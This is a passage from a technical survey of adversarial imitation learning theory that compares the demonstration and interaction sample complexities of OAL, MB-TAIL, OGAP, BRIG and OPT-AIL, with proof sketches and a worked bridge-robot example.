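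Neither count includes demonstrations, which the learner still needs to estimate Φ_E. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

N ≥ 2H² log(2d/δ)/ε²

trajectories bring all d feature totals within ε of their expected values with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear. It returns when every state-action pair has a reward of its own. For that case Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, put both algorithms at order H²|S|/ε² trajectories and report that this is tight in the worst case.

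### GAIL as occupancy matching

Solving a decision problem in every round is expensive when the problem is large. Ho and Ermon's GAIL (2016) takes a single policy-improvement step per round instead, and Shani and colleagues credit it with pioneering this. GAIL also changed how the field writes the game. In place of a fixed reward class, it puts a penalty ψ(r) on the reward:

min over π, max over r of [ V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) − ψ(r) ]

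with an additional bonus for random behaviour by the policy, which we can leave aside here. Because returns are linear in occupancy, the inner maximum depends on the policy only through the difference d_E − d_π between the two occupancy measures. In convex analysis this maximum is the conjugate of ψ, written ψ*(d_E − d_π). Finding the reward and then improving the policy is therefore the same as bringing the learner's occupancy close to the expert's, with ψ* as the measure of closeness. A penalty that is 0 inside R and infinite outside it gives back the game over a reward class.

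GAIL's particular penalty turns the inner problem into classification. A classifier D assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, and training maximises

Σ over h, s, a of [ d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D) ]

The best classifier is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π). With this classifier the sum equals, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancies, which is smallest when they are equal. If the expert always rolls slowly and the learner turns with probability 0.1, their occupancies for slow rolling on the bridge at the second step are 1 and 0.81, so D = 1/1.81 ≈ 0.55. For turning they are 0 and 0.09, so D = 0. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the reward is about 0.80 for slow rolling and 0 for turning. As the learner approaches the expert, D approaches ½ everywhere the expert goes, and the reward stops distinguishing the learner from the expert.

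This equivalence holds for exact occupancies and exact solutions of both problems. It does not establish how many demonstrations or episodes are needed, or whether alternating small steps reach the solution. Later work on neural networks addresses the question of alternating steps. With finite data, the classifier can also overfit to the demonstrations. In a continuous environment hardly any state recurs exactly, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can perfectly separate the learner's samples from the expert's even if both follow the same policy. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes GAIL as learning better policies than BC but needing many interactions before the adversarial training converges.

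### Online Apprenticeship Learning

When the dynamics are unknown, one option is to estimate them from the demonstrations and then proceed as before. Syed and Schapire sketched how their method might apply in this setting. This approach requires many demonstrations, because they contain little information about what happens off the expert's path. According to Xu, Li and colleagues, estimating the dynamics adds on the order of H⁶|S|³|A|/ε³ trajectories to the number Syed and Schapire's algorithm needs, and H⁸|S|³|A|/ε⁵ to the number Abbeel and Ng's needs. With ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, the smaller term is 4 trillion trajectories.

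Shani and colleagues let the learner gather this information itself. Their algorithm, Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL), uses costs, but the rewards version is equivalent. It keeps a table of how often each action led to each next state, which serves as an estimate P̂ of the dynamics. After each episode k it does the following:

1. It evaluates the current policy under the current reward in the estimated model, adding a bonus b to every reward:
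 Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + b_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)], with s′ drawn from P̂.
2. It updates the policy, making π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp(η Q_h(s, a)).
3. It moves the reward of each state-action pair by α(d̂_E − d̂_k) and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

η and α are step sizes, d̂_E is the fraction of demonstrations that contain the pair at step h, and d̂_k is the learner's occupancy in the estimated model. Both updates use mirror descent, which follows the gradient of the current objective while penalising distance from the previous choice. The policy update measures that distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which produces the exponential, and the reward update uses squared distance, which produces a gradient step followed by clipping.

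OAL changes its policy in small steps. In the bridge problem with K = 1,000, the step size in the proof is η = √(2 log|A|/(H²K)) ≈ 0.016. If rolling slowly has a value of 3 and turning has a value of 0, one update lowers the odds of turning rather than rolling slowly by about 5%, and 100 updates lower them to about 1/109 of their starting value. OAL makes one backward pass per episode to evaluate its current policy, and never computes an optimal policy for any of its rewards.

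The bonus makes the learner optimistic. It equals

b_h(s, a) = √( 4H²|S| log(3H²|S||A|K/δ′) / n )

where n is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s at step h, and δ′ is a small failure probability. The algorithm caps Q at the largest return still possible, so an action with few trials looks as good as any action could be. The constants guard against the worst case. On the bridge, with two states, three actions, K = 1,000 and δ′ = 0.1, the bonus is about 32/√n. Even an action that the learner has tried in all 1,000 episodes has a bonus of about 1, a third of the highest possible return.

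### The bound and its two rates

Write ⟨r, d⟩ for the return of a policy with occupancy d under reward r, and let E be the largest value of |⟨r, d_E − d̂_E⟩| over all rewards in R. E measures how badly the demonstrations can misrepresent the expert. The two updates have no-regret guarantees. The policy's regret bound, Reg_π, holds against every fixed policy and so against the expert:

Σ ⟨r_k, d_E − d_k⟩ ≤ Reg_π

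The reward's regret bound, Reg_r, holds against every fixed reward r, with the estimated expert in place of the true one:

Σ ⟨r, d̂_E − d_k⟩ ≤ Σ ⟨r_k, d̂_E − d_k⟩ + Reg_r

The expert's total lead over the learner under any fixed reward r is Σ⟨r, d_E − d_k⟩. Swapping d_E for d̂_E costs at most KE, and we can apply the reward's guarantee. Swapping d̂_E back for d_E on the right-hand side costs at most KE again, because each r_k also belongs to R, and the policy's guarantee then applies. Altogether,

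max over r in R of Σ ⟨r, d_E − d_k⟩ ≤ Reg_π + Reg_r + 2KE

This is a slightly shortened form of the argument by Shani and colleagues, who adapted it from the theory of repeated games. They take Reg_π from earlier results on optimistic mirror descent and split Reg_r into the error of computing the learner's occupancy in an estimated model and the ordinary regret of gradient steps. Both come out at order √(H⁴|S|²|A|K). Hoeffding's inequality bounds E by order √(H³|S||A|/N), so the regret is of order

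√(H⁴|S|²|A|K) + K√(H³|S||A|/N)

up to logarithms.

The interaction term grows like √K because the learner's estimates improve as it acts. After n trials of an action, its estimate of what follows is off by about 1/√n. Over K episodes these errors add up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, which is less than 2√K. The demonstrations, however, are fixed. If the expert happens to roll fast more often in them than it usually does, the resulting error is the same in every episode, and the loss grows in proportion to K. Running 100 times as many episodes multiplies the interaction term by 10 and the expert term by 100. The total regret grows like √K only if N grows along with K.

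To get a mixed policy with a gap of order ε, the learner therefore needs order H⁴|S|²|A|/ε² episodes and H³|S||A|/ε² demonstrations. Xu, Li and colleagues state that OAL needs H²|S|/ε² demonstrations. They consider only deterministic experts, which always take the same action in a given state at a given step, so the expert's occupancy has at most |S| non-zero entries per step.

Whether an imitator should explore at all was an open question before this. Abbeel and Ng had argued in 2005 that it need not, in a setting where the learner observes the true costs. Shani and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires order 1/ε³ expert trajectories, enough to map the states the expert visits, and order 1/ε⁵ interactions, which corresponds to regret of order K^(4/5). OAL's bound holds for any number of demonstrations. In a test with few states, Shani and colleagues also found that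 starting OAL from a cloned policy lowered its regret further, and that BC alone was enough when demonstrations were plentiful.

### Exploring first: MB-TAIL

OAL explores for whichever reward is current. Xu, Li and colleagues separate exploration from learning the reward and policy. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning), begins with reward-free exploration, gathering episodes until its model P̂ predicts the return of every policy under every bounded reward to within ε. It can then update the reward and the policy in response to each other inside the model, without further episodes. The rewards may depend on the policies in any way, because the model is accurate for all policies and bounded rewards simultaneously.

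If the model's predictions are off by at most ε_model, the estimate of the expert's occupancy by at most ε_expert and the optimisation by at most ε_opt, the resulting policy has a gap of at most

2ε_expert + 2ε_model + ε_opt

This holds for any exploration method and any estimator that meet the conditions, so improving either one directly improves the overall result. MB-TAIL explores with RF-Express, a published method that needs on the order of H³|S|²|A|/ε² episodes.

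MB-TAIL needs fewer demonstrations than earlier algorithms because it better estimates how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. Earlier algorithms used the plain frequencies in the data. MB-TAIL adapts an idea from MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020 for known dynamics. The method requires a deterministic expert, so that one visit to a state reveals everything about the expert's behaviour there. It splits the demonstrations into two halves. The first half gives the expert's action in every state it contains. If the dynamics were known, the algorithm could compute the probability of each path that stays within those states. Since they are unknown, it estimates these probabilities by running order H²|S|/ε² episodes in which it imitates the recorded actions. It needs the second half only to estimate the frequency of paths that enter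 a state missing from the first.

Such paths are rare, so the number of demonstrations needed falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. At each step, the states missing from the first half of the demonstrations have a total probability of order |S|/N, so an episode meets one of them with probability of order at most H|S|/N. A frequency estimate for an event of probability q is off by about √(q/N). Adding these errors over |S| states gives at most order |S|√H/N for a single step, and adding over H steps gives H^(3/2)|S|/N. Setting this equal to ε yields order H^(3/2)|S|/ε demonstrations. With plain frequencies, the events to estimate are not rare, so the error shrinks only like 1/√N.

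Xu, Li and colleagues compare this with a lower bound of order H^(3/2)/ε, which applies even to learners that know the dynamics. MB-TAIL therefore has the best possible dependence on H and ε, although the bound does not establish whether the factor |S| is necessary. Their theorem gives an interaction complexity of H³|S|²|A|/ε², which is lower than OAL's by a factor of H. A later paper by Li and colleagues gives this rate with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² in its text, but its table agrees with the original theorem.

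MB-TAIL can also return a single policy in place of a mixture, because it can compute the necessary occupancies in its model.

MB-TAIL was tested on Reset Cliff, a problem known to be hard for imitation methods, with 100 expert trajectories and 20 random seeds. It had a smaller gap than OAL after the same number of interactions, and after about 500 interactions it overtook the two algorithms that estimate dynamics from demonstrations. These results agree with the order of the bounds, but they are modest evidence because they come from one synthetic problem of a kind that earlier theory had singled out.

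The requirement of a deterministic expert matters more. If the expert chooses between rolling slowly and rolling fast with equal probability, the learner can infer little about the expert's next choice from one demonstration of a slow roll, and it cannot learn the rest from its own episodes. Reward-free exploration also requires the learner to find out how every reachable part of the environment works, including parts that neither the expert nor any sensible imitator would visit.

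### Linear models

All the bounds for tabular problems grow with |S|, so they give no guarantee when the state includes a continuous position or speed. Xu, Li and colleagues extended MB-TAIL to problems where the states are already sorted into a small number of groups, and replaced |S| with the number of groups. States in the same group must have the same true reward, the same transition probabilities to other groups and the same expert action. Checking the reward condition requires some knowledge of the true reward, which nobody has specified.

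Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, instead assume that the dynamics are linear in known features:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) · θ_h

Only the d numbers in θ_h are unknown. Suppose an engineer has ten simulators of the bridge, each for a different wind, and the real bridge behaves like a weighted average of them. The ten predictions are the features, and the weights are θ_h. This is a linear mixture model. The rewards are also linear, and the algorithm learns their weights.

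Their algorithm is OGAP, short for optimistic generative adversarial policy optimisation; later papers call it OGAIL. Like OAL, it updates the policy by mirror descent with optimistic value estimates, and the reward by projected gradient steps. Its regret is of order

H²d^(3/2)√K + K H^(3/2) d/√N

which again has an interaction term in √K and an expert term linear in K. For a gap of ε this means order H⁴d³/ε² episodes and H³d²/ε² demonstrations. The gain depends on having a few good features. Writing an arbitrary table in this form takes one feature for every combination of state, action and next state, so d = |S|²|A|, and the bound is then far worse than OAL's.

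Liu and colleagues also analysed an offline version, in which the learner cannot interact with the environment but has additional recordings of non-expert behaviour. The learner lowers its value estimates where the data are thin, because it cannot test them. How well it does depends on whether the recordings cover the states the expert visits.

In a linear Markov decision process, a different model, the features describe only the current state and action:

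P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′)

The unknown part μ_h is now a set of d functions of the next state, which may be impossible to learn in full, but the learner does not need them. For any value function V over next states, the expected value after action a is φ(s, a) · Σ μ_h(s′)V(s′), a weighted sum of the same d features. If the reward is also linear in these features, so is every Q-function, and the learner can estimate it by linear regression. BRIG (Viano and two co-authors, 2024) evaluates its policies in this way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues list it as using order H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² episodes. The order for demonstrations is lower than OGAP's by a factor of Hd, and the order for episodes has the same form, though d counts different features in the two models. In this setting, Xu, Zhang and colleagues' more general method, OPT-AIL, uses the same order of demonstrations as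 BRIG and order H⁵d²/ε² episodes, which is lower than BRIG's when d is larger than H.

Moulin and colleagues (2025) also removed the actions from the demonstrations, as happens when the learner has only video of the expert. BC cannot use such data because it has no actions to fit, but AIL can still compare how often the expert and the learner visit each state. In the bridge example, the recordings would show that the expert never lands in the river, and the learner would discover through practice that rolling at either speed keeps it out of the river. It could not learn to prefer slow rolling, so the approach suits only rewards that depend on the state alone.

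Their setting is a linear model with an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Li and colleagues report an upper bound of order W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) on the number of demonstrations needed, where W limits the size of the reward's weights. The number of features, d, does not appear because the length of the error in an averaged vector does not depend on how many entries the vector has. Moulin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order, so this order cannot be improved. The bounds on interaction still differ, since the algorithm needs order d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²) and the lower bound is d/((1 − γ)²ε²).

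### The rates on one scale

The table scales these results so that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and all entries omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Environment | Expert | Demonstrations N | Learner's episodes K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | table | deterministic | H²S/ε | none |
| OAL (2021) | table | any | H³SA/ε² (H²S/ε² if deterministic) | H⁴S²A/ε² |
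| OGAP (2021) | linear mixture | any | H³d²/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| MB-TAIL (2023) | table | deterministic | H^(3/2)S/ε | H³S²A/ε² |
| BRIG (2024) | linear | any | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| State-only method (2025) | linear, discounted | any | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) | d³/((1 − γ)^4.5 ε²) |

For ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, the formulas say that OAL needs 10,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert and 400 million episodes, while MB-TAIL needs about 3,200 and 40 million. The formulas leave out constants that could be large, so these figures are not predictions, but their ratios indicate how the methods compare in the worst case. In every row that has an entry for K, learning the dynamics accounts for most of the data required.

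With a deterministic expert and ε = 0.1, OAL's bound on the number of demonstrations is ten times BC's, and OAL also needs episodes of interaction with the environment. MB-TAIL's bound is lower than BC's by a factor of √H. These are worst-case upper bounds, though, and on some structured problems the number of demonstrations AIL needs does not grow with the horizon.

### Why the bonuses do not carry over to neural networks

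OAL's bonus depends on n, the number of times the learner has taken the same action in the same state. When the states are images from a robot's camera, the same image almost never appears twice, so nearly every count stays at 0 or 1 and nearly every action gets the maximum bonus. The bonus therefore doesn't distinguish familiar places from unexplored ones.

OGAP and BRIG replace counts with a covariance matrix. If x is the feature vector of a state-action pair, the learner sums x xᵀ over every pair it has tried and adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to get Λ. The bonus is proportional to √(xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x), which is small when earlier feature vectors point in the direction of x and large otherwise. The tabular bonus is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, where Λ holds the counts and the bonus for a pair tried n times is proportional to 1/√(n + λ).

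The bonus requires features that stay fixed throughout learning. A neural network's features change with each update, so a matrix built from earlier features no longer describes the data in terms of the current ones. Recomputing the matrix from all stored data after every update would be slow, as would inverting it for a network with thousands of features. Even then, the bonus would lack its justification, because the proofs show that it exceeds the estimation error when the dynamics are exactly linear in the features, and nothing guarantees this for features that are still changing.

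Experiments with neural networks have therefore followed the theory only in part. Shani and colleagues built a neural version of OAL for simulated robots. It approximates the two mirror-descent updates with gradient steps and uses several techniques to keep the learned costs bounded and smooth. Their description includes no exploration bonus. The neural version performed at least as well as GAIL in their tests, which supports using the difference in returns as the objective, but the √K theorem does not apply to this version. Xu, Zhang and colleagues left MB-TAIL and OGAP out of their neural-network experiments because the bonuses were too hard to implement. OPT-AIL instead builds optimism into the loss that trains the Q-function.

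## The first guarantee for general function approximation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues presented OPT-AIL (optimization-based adversarial imitation learning) at NeurIPS 2024. It does not need to measure how familiar a state is. In each round it solves two optimisation problems, one over rewards and one over Q-functions. The learner explores because the loss is lower for Q-functions that predict a high return. Their theorem bounds the number of demonstrations and episodes needed for any reward class and Q-class that satisfy four assumptions, and they describe it as the first such guarantee for AIL. Unlike MB-TAIL, OPT-AIL allows the expert's policy to be stochastic, and the proof does not rely on the expert being good at the task.

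### The four assumptions

For each step h, the learner has a class R_h of rewards with values between 0 and 1 and a class F_h of candidate Q-functions with values between 0 and H. It may combine any members of R_1, …, R_H into a reward r, and R is the set of all these combinations. After the last step nothing remains to earn, so F_{H+1} contains only the zero function. Write Q⋆(r) for the optimal Q-function under r, and T_h^r for the Bellman operator that uses r as its reward. Xu, Zhang and colleagues assume:

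1. Reward realizability: r⋆ is in R.
2. Q-realizability: for every r in R, the class F contains Q⋆(r).
3. Bellman completeness: for every r in R, every step h and every f in F_{h+1}, the function T_h^r f is in F_h.
4. A small generalised eluder coefficient: a number d, which measures how often a learner can be wrong in new places after fitting its old data, is small.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs Q-realizability and completeness for only one reward. In the bridge example, suppose R_h contains the rewards that give c_h, a number between 0 and 1, for rolling slowly and 0 for everything else. If every c_h were known, one Q-function per step would be enough. But AIL may choose any c_h in this range. The optimal values at step 2 are c_2 + c_3 for rolling slowly, c_3 for rolling fast and 0 for turning, so F_2 needs a function for every pair (c_2, c_3). F_1 needs one for every c_1 and every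 sum c_2 + c_3 between 0 and 2.

Completeness for every reward implies Q-realizability. Applying the Bellman operator for step H to the zero function gives the last step of Q⋆(r), so F_H must contain it, and repeating the argument backward covers the earlier steps. Completeness also requires the Q-class to be large. For any fixed f in F_{h+1}, F_h must contain r_h + E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)] for every r_h in R_h. These are the functions in R_h, all shifted by the same function of state and action, so F_h is at least about as large as R_h.

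### The generalised eluder coefficient

Suppose π_k acts greedily on a Q-function Q^k, always taking the action with the highest value. Its Bellman error under the current reward is

e_h^k(s, a) = Q_h^k(s, a) − (T_h^{r_k} Q_{h+1}^k)(s, a)

Every episode starts in the same state s_1, so Q^k predicts a return of max over a of Q_1^k(s_1, a). Expanding the Bellman errors step by step shows that this prediction exceeds the true return V(π_k, r_k) by exactly

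Σ over h of E[ e_h^k(s_h, a_h) ], with states and actions from π_k

The learner can make the Bellman error small only on paths that it has already taken, while this sum concerns the path of the new policy. Let B_k be the expected squared Bellman error of Q^k, summed over all steps and over the earlier policies π_1, …, π_{k−1}. The generalised eluder coefficient is the smallest d for which

Σ over k of [ max over a of Q_1^k(s_1, a) − V(π_k, r_k) ] ≤ (μ/2) Σ over k of B_k + d/(2μ) + √(dHK) + ε′HK

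holds for every μ > 0, every sequence of rewards from R and every sequence of Q-functions from F with their greedy policies. The small number ε′ sets a tolerance. With the best choice of μ, the first two terms on the right become √(d · Σ B_k). A small d therefore means that functions that fit the old paths well can't keep mispredicting new ones.

For example, take a one-step task with 1,000 buttons that all earn 0. Suppose F contains every function of the button, and in round k the learner picks the function that predicts 1 for button k and 0 for the others. It presses button k, and its prediction is off by 1. B_k is still 0, because the function was correct for every button pressed earlier. After 1,000 rounds the errors total 1,000, so the inequality holds only if d is about 1,000 or more. If instead every function in F and every reward in R gives all buttons the same value, each press is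 evidence about all of them, and d ≈ 7.5 is enough for 1,000 rounds. The coefficient depends on how far experience generalises within the class, and the number of buttons matters only if each has to be learned separately.

Zhong and colleagues introduced the coefficient in 2022 for a fixed reward. Xu, Zhang and colleagues let the reward change in every round and measure the errors on all earlier paths under the newest reward, r_k. The rewards may all be the same, so the adapted coefficient is at least as large as the original coefficient for any fixed reward in R.

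Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite the earlier work for the fact that tables, linear Markov decision processes and several wider families of problems have small coefficients, but those results concern fixed rewards. A changing reward causes no difficulty in linear models. If rewards and Q-functions are weighted sums of the features φ(s, a), so is the Bellman error. A new reward then changes only the weights, and the argument for a fixed reward already allows arbitrary weights in each round. In a nonlinear class, a changing reward can produce error functions that no single reward would, and their paper gives no general bound on how much this raises d.

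### One round of OPT-AIL

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward and policy. In round k it does the following:

1. It runs the previous policy π_{k−1} for one episode and stores the trajectory.
2. It chooses r_k by a no-regret method. The loss of a reward r in an earlier round i is V̂(π_i, r) − V̂(π_E, r), where V̂(π_i, r) is the total of r along the one trajectory from π_i and V̂(π_E, r) is the average total over the N demonstrations.
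3. It chooses Q^k to minimise BE_k(Q) − λ · max over a of Q_1(s_1, a), where BE_k estimates the squared Bellman error on all stored trajectories under r_k and λ is a positive constant.
4. It sets π_k to the greedy policy of Q^k.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of π_1, …, π_K at random.

In the bridge example, suppose the expert always rolls slowly and the initial policy immediately turns into the river. Every entry of the reward starts at 0.5, and the no-regret method is projected gradient descent with step size 0.1. The first update raises the reward for slow rolling to 0.6 at all three steps. It lowers the reward to 0.4 for turning at the first step and for being in the river at the second and third. Neither the expert nor the initial policy rolls fast, so the reward for fast rolling stays at 0.5.

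Now let F contain every function with values between 0 and 3. The stored trajectory fixes the value of turning at the first step, which is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. The data don't constrain the value of rolling, so the bonus for a high initial value raises the value of one of the two rolling speeds to 3, the highest in the class. Suppose it is fast rolling. The robot tries it and stays on the bridge.

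The bonus in the loss applies only to the first state, but it also drives exploration later in the episode. The expert never rolls fast, so the next update lowers the reward for fast rolling at the first step from 0.5 to 0.4. To keep a value of 3 for fast rolling without a Bellman error on the new transition, Q^k must assign 2.6 to some action on the bridge at the second step. The data do not rule this out for an action that the robot has not yet tried, so it may try one next. Each episode in which the robot stays on the bridge moves the excess value to a later step, until it reaches actions whose outcomes the learner knows. A tabular method such as OAL needs a separate bonus at every state and action for the same effect.

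### The subtracted term in the Bellman loss

For a stored step from state s through action a to state s′, the natural squared loss is

( Q_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a) − max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) )²

Let E_h(Q_h, Q_{h+1}) be the sum of this loss over the stored trajectories. When the dynamics are random, minimising E_h over both functions is a mistake. Suppose that at the second step a gust blows the robot into the river half the time, even if it rolls. Under r⋆, being on the bridge at the last step is worth 1 and being in the river is worth 0, so rolling at the second step is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The targets for this value are 2 and 1, each half the time, so even the correct function has an average squared loss of 0.25. Moving the two last-step values towards each other, to 0.75 and 0.25, brings the targets closer together. It causes an error at the last step but lowers the total:

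| | Correct values (1 and 0) | False values (0.75 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Loss at step 3 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total after subtraction | 0 | 0.0625 |

OPT-AIL therefore subtracts the smallest loss that any function in F_h could reach with the same next-step function:

BE_k(Q) = Σ over h of [ E_h(Q_h, Q_{h+1}) − min over f in F_h of E_h(f, Q_{h+1}) ]

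In the example, the best fit at step 2 has a loss of 0.25 for the correct values and 0.0625 for the false ones. This part of the loss is entirely noise from the gust. Subtracting it leaves only the error at step 3, which is smaller for the correct values.

The method depends on Bellman completeness. If F_h contains T_h^r Q_{h+1}, the loss of the best fit can fall to the noise level. Otherwise the best fit may be poor, and subtracting its loss then removes real error along with the noise. The subtraction also makes the optimisation harder, because evaluating BE_k for one candidate Q requires solving another regression at every step.

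### The policy step in Maximize to Explore

OPT-AIL takes its loss for the Q-functions from *Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The algorithm in that paper, MEX, solves reinforcement learning problems with a fixed reward. In each episode, it picks the hypothesis, for example a Q-function, that maximises the predicted optimal return minus a multiple of the estimation error. If the multiple is 1/λ, multiplying this objective by −λ gives the OPT-AIL loss.

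Earlier algorithms for general function classes either kept a confidence set of all hypotheses that fit the data well enough and searched it for the most optimistic one, or sampled hypotheses from a complicated distribution. Deep reinforcement learning often uses an ensemble of networks instead, which takes a lot of computation and has no guarantee beyond tabular and linear problems. MEX replaces the confidence set with a single unconstrained objective. Liu, Lu and colleagues fix the weight in this objective before learning starts, so the algorithm does not have to adjust a multiplier in an inner loop until a constraint holds.

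The right weight λ on high values depends on the number of episodes K. Suppose a function overestimates the initial value by 1 because it has a Bellman error of 1 at one action. Each trial of that action adds about 1 to BE_k, while the bonus for the overestimate stays at λ, so the learner drops the function after about λ trials. With K = 10,000 and λ = √K = 100, the mistake affects about 100 episodes, or 1% of the total. With λ = 10,000, the learner might never correct it. With λ close to 0, chance errors in BE_k could outweigh the bonus, and the learner might reject the correct function and stop exploring too early.

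The regret bound for MEX is of order √(dK) times a polynomial in H. OPT-AIL has to control a similar quantity under less favourable conditions:

| | MEX | OPT-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | fixed and given | new in every round |
| Comparison | best policy | expert |
| Optimal Q-functions that F must contain | one | one for each reward in R |
| The Bellman loss must be accurate for | every Q-function | every pair of Q-function and reward |
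| Demonstrations | none | N trajectories |

Liu, Lu and colleagues also extended MEX to zero-sum Markov games, where two players with opposite interests act in the same environment. That extension does not cover AIL, because the opponent in AIL chooses the payoffs instead of choosing actions under fixed payoffs, and how good that choice is depends on how the expert behaves.

### The theorem

Write C_R and C_F for the largest covering numbers of R_h and F_h at any step. The accuracy of the covers shrinks with ε, but it affects the bounds only through logarithms. Let ε_r be the average regret of the reward learner on its estimated losses, and let ε_Q be the largest amount by which the loss of Q^k exceeds the true minimum in any round. Theorem 1 of Xu, Zhang and colleagues gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable λ, an imitation gap of at most

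ε + ε_r + ε_Q/λ

if the numbers of demonstrations and episodes are at least of order

N: H² log(C_R/δ) / ε²

K: [ H⁴ d log(H d C_F C_R/(δε)) + H² log(1/δ) ] / ε²

The two extra terms in the gap allow for imperfect optimisation. For convex rewards and losses, ε_r shrinks like 1/√K, so more rounds make it negligible. The other term, ε_Q/λ, stays below ε if ε_Q is less than λε, a limit that grows like √K because λ does. However, BE_k is a sum over all stored episodes, and at the K that the theorem requires, this limit is of order ε²/d per episode. Halving ε therefore means the optimiser must come four times as close to the minimum, on average over episodes.

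The constants are large. The explicit version in the appendix requires about 83,000 · H⁴d/ε² episodes and 144 · H²/ε² expert demonstrations, each multiplied by a logarithm. With ten steps, d = 10 and a target gap of 1 out of a possible 10, that is about 8 billion episodes and 14,400 demonstrations before the logarithms. These numbers are far beyond what anyone would collect for a ten-step task, so the theorem shows how the requirements grow but doesn't give a realistic estimate of the data a project needs.

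Setting λ correctly also requires knowing d, the covering numbers, and the total number of episodes in advance. For most classes nobody knows d, so a user would have to tune λ by trial and error.

### Why the reward error is small

The proof starts from the split into reward error and policy error. In the reward error, replacing true returns by estimates gives the regret ε_r plus four sampling errors, two for the expert and two for the learner. Altogether the reward error is at most about

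2H√(log(6C_R/δ)/N) + 2H√(log(3/δ)/K) + ε_r

The covering number appears only beside N because the algorithm reuses the demonstrations in every round but collects new episodes from the learner after fixing r_k and π_k.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues save a factor of H in the number of demonstrations by bounding the error in estimating the expert's reward separately at each step. A single step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so its error is of order √(log(C_R)/N). Adding H such errors gives a total of order H√(log(C_R)/N), which leads to the H² in the theorem. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to whole-episode returns would require order H³ log(C_R)/ε² demonstrations. The extra factor of H arises because R contains every combination of rewards from the H steps, so its cover can have as many as C_R^H members, and the logarithm of that number is H log C_R.

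### Why the policy error is small

The policy error in round k is at most V⋆(r_k) − V(π_k, r_k), the learner's shortfall from the best policy for r_k. With U_k = max over a of Q_1^k(s_1, a) for the return that Q^k predicts, this equals

[ V⋆(r_k) − U_k ] + [ U_k − V(π_k, r_k) ]

The proof bounds each bracket in terms of B_k, the squared Bellman error on old paths, in such a way that B_k cancels.

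Consider first how far the prediction U_k can fall below V⋆(r_k). By Q-realizability, the optimal Q-function Q⋆(r_k) was one of the candidates when the algorithm chose Q^k, so the loss of Q^k is at most ε_Q higher. Rearranging gives

V⋆(r_k) − U_k ≤ [ BE_k(Q⋆(r_k)) − BE_k(Q^k) + ε_Q ] / λ

The true Bellman error of Q⋆(r_k) is 0, and the proof shows that its estimate is at most about 16H⁴L, where L is the logarithm of C_F C_R multiplied by K, H and 1/δ. For the chosen function, the estimate is at least ½B_k − 41H⁴L. The bracket is therefore at most

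[ 57H⁴L − ½B_k + ε_Q ] / λ

If Q^k fits the old data badly, B_k is large and the right-hand side is negative. The algorithm selects a badly fitting function only if that function predicts a higher return, so Q^k must then overestimate the true return.

The remaining bracket is the amount by which the policy falls short of its own prediction, and here the generalised eluder coefficient comes in. Its definition holds for every μ, so we can choose μ = 1/λ:

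Σ over k of [ U_k − V(π_k, r_k) ] ≤ Σ over k of B_k/(2λ) + λd/2 + √(dHK) + ε′HK

When we add the two bounds over all rounds, the terms in B_k cancel exactly. Dividing by K leaves an average policy error of at most

(57H⁴L + ε_Q)/λ + λd/(2K) + √(dH/K) + ε′H

The proof sets ε′ to ε/H, which turns the last term into ε. A larger λ reduces the first term, which comes from noise in the Bellman estimates, but increases the second, which comes from exploring false promises. The two are equal, ignoring ε_Q, when

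λ = √(114 K H⁴ L / d)

Together they are then √(114 H⁴ d L / K), and requiring this to be of order ε gives K of order H⁴dL/ε².

### How noise in the Bellman loss affects the rate

The argument works only because the noise terms 16H⁴L and 41H⁴L barely grow with K. Random errors summed over K episodes would normally grow to order √K. With errors of that size, even the best λ would leave a policy error of order K^(−1/4), and the learner would need order 1/ε⁴ episodes.

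The subtraction in the Bellman loss prevents this. For a fixed reward, a fixed pair of functions Q_h and Q_{h+1}, and a single transition, let X be the squared loss of Q_h minus the squared loss of the exact Bellman target T_h^r Q_{h+1}. The mean of X is the squared Bellman error, and its variance is at most 16H² times that mean. Where Q_h equals the target, the two losses are equal and X is 0, whatever the next state is. The noise therefore shrinks with the Bellman error. Xu, Zhang and colleagues combine this variance bound with Freedman's inequality, a bound for sums of dependent quantities that takes their variance into account, to get an error of order H² times a logarithm.

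Of the remaining two factors of H in the H⁴, one comes from adding the loss over H steps. The other arises because the proof covers the Q-functions and rewards of all steps jointly, which multiplies the logarithm by H. This factor appears avoidable because the loss at step h involves only Q_h, Q_{h+1} and r_h. A separate count for each step, like the one for the demonstrations, should reduce the bound to order H³d/ε² times a logarithm.

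### How the reward class affects the number of episodes

The estimates in OPT-AIL must be accurate for every pair of Q-function and reward, because r_k depends on the trajectories used in the Bellman regression. This requirement adds a log C_R term to the log C_F term that MEX also has.

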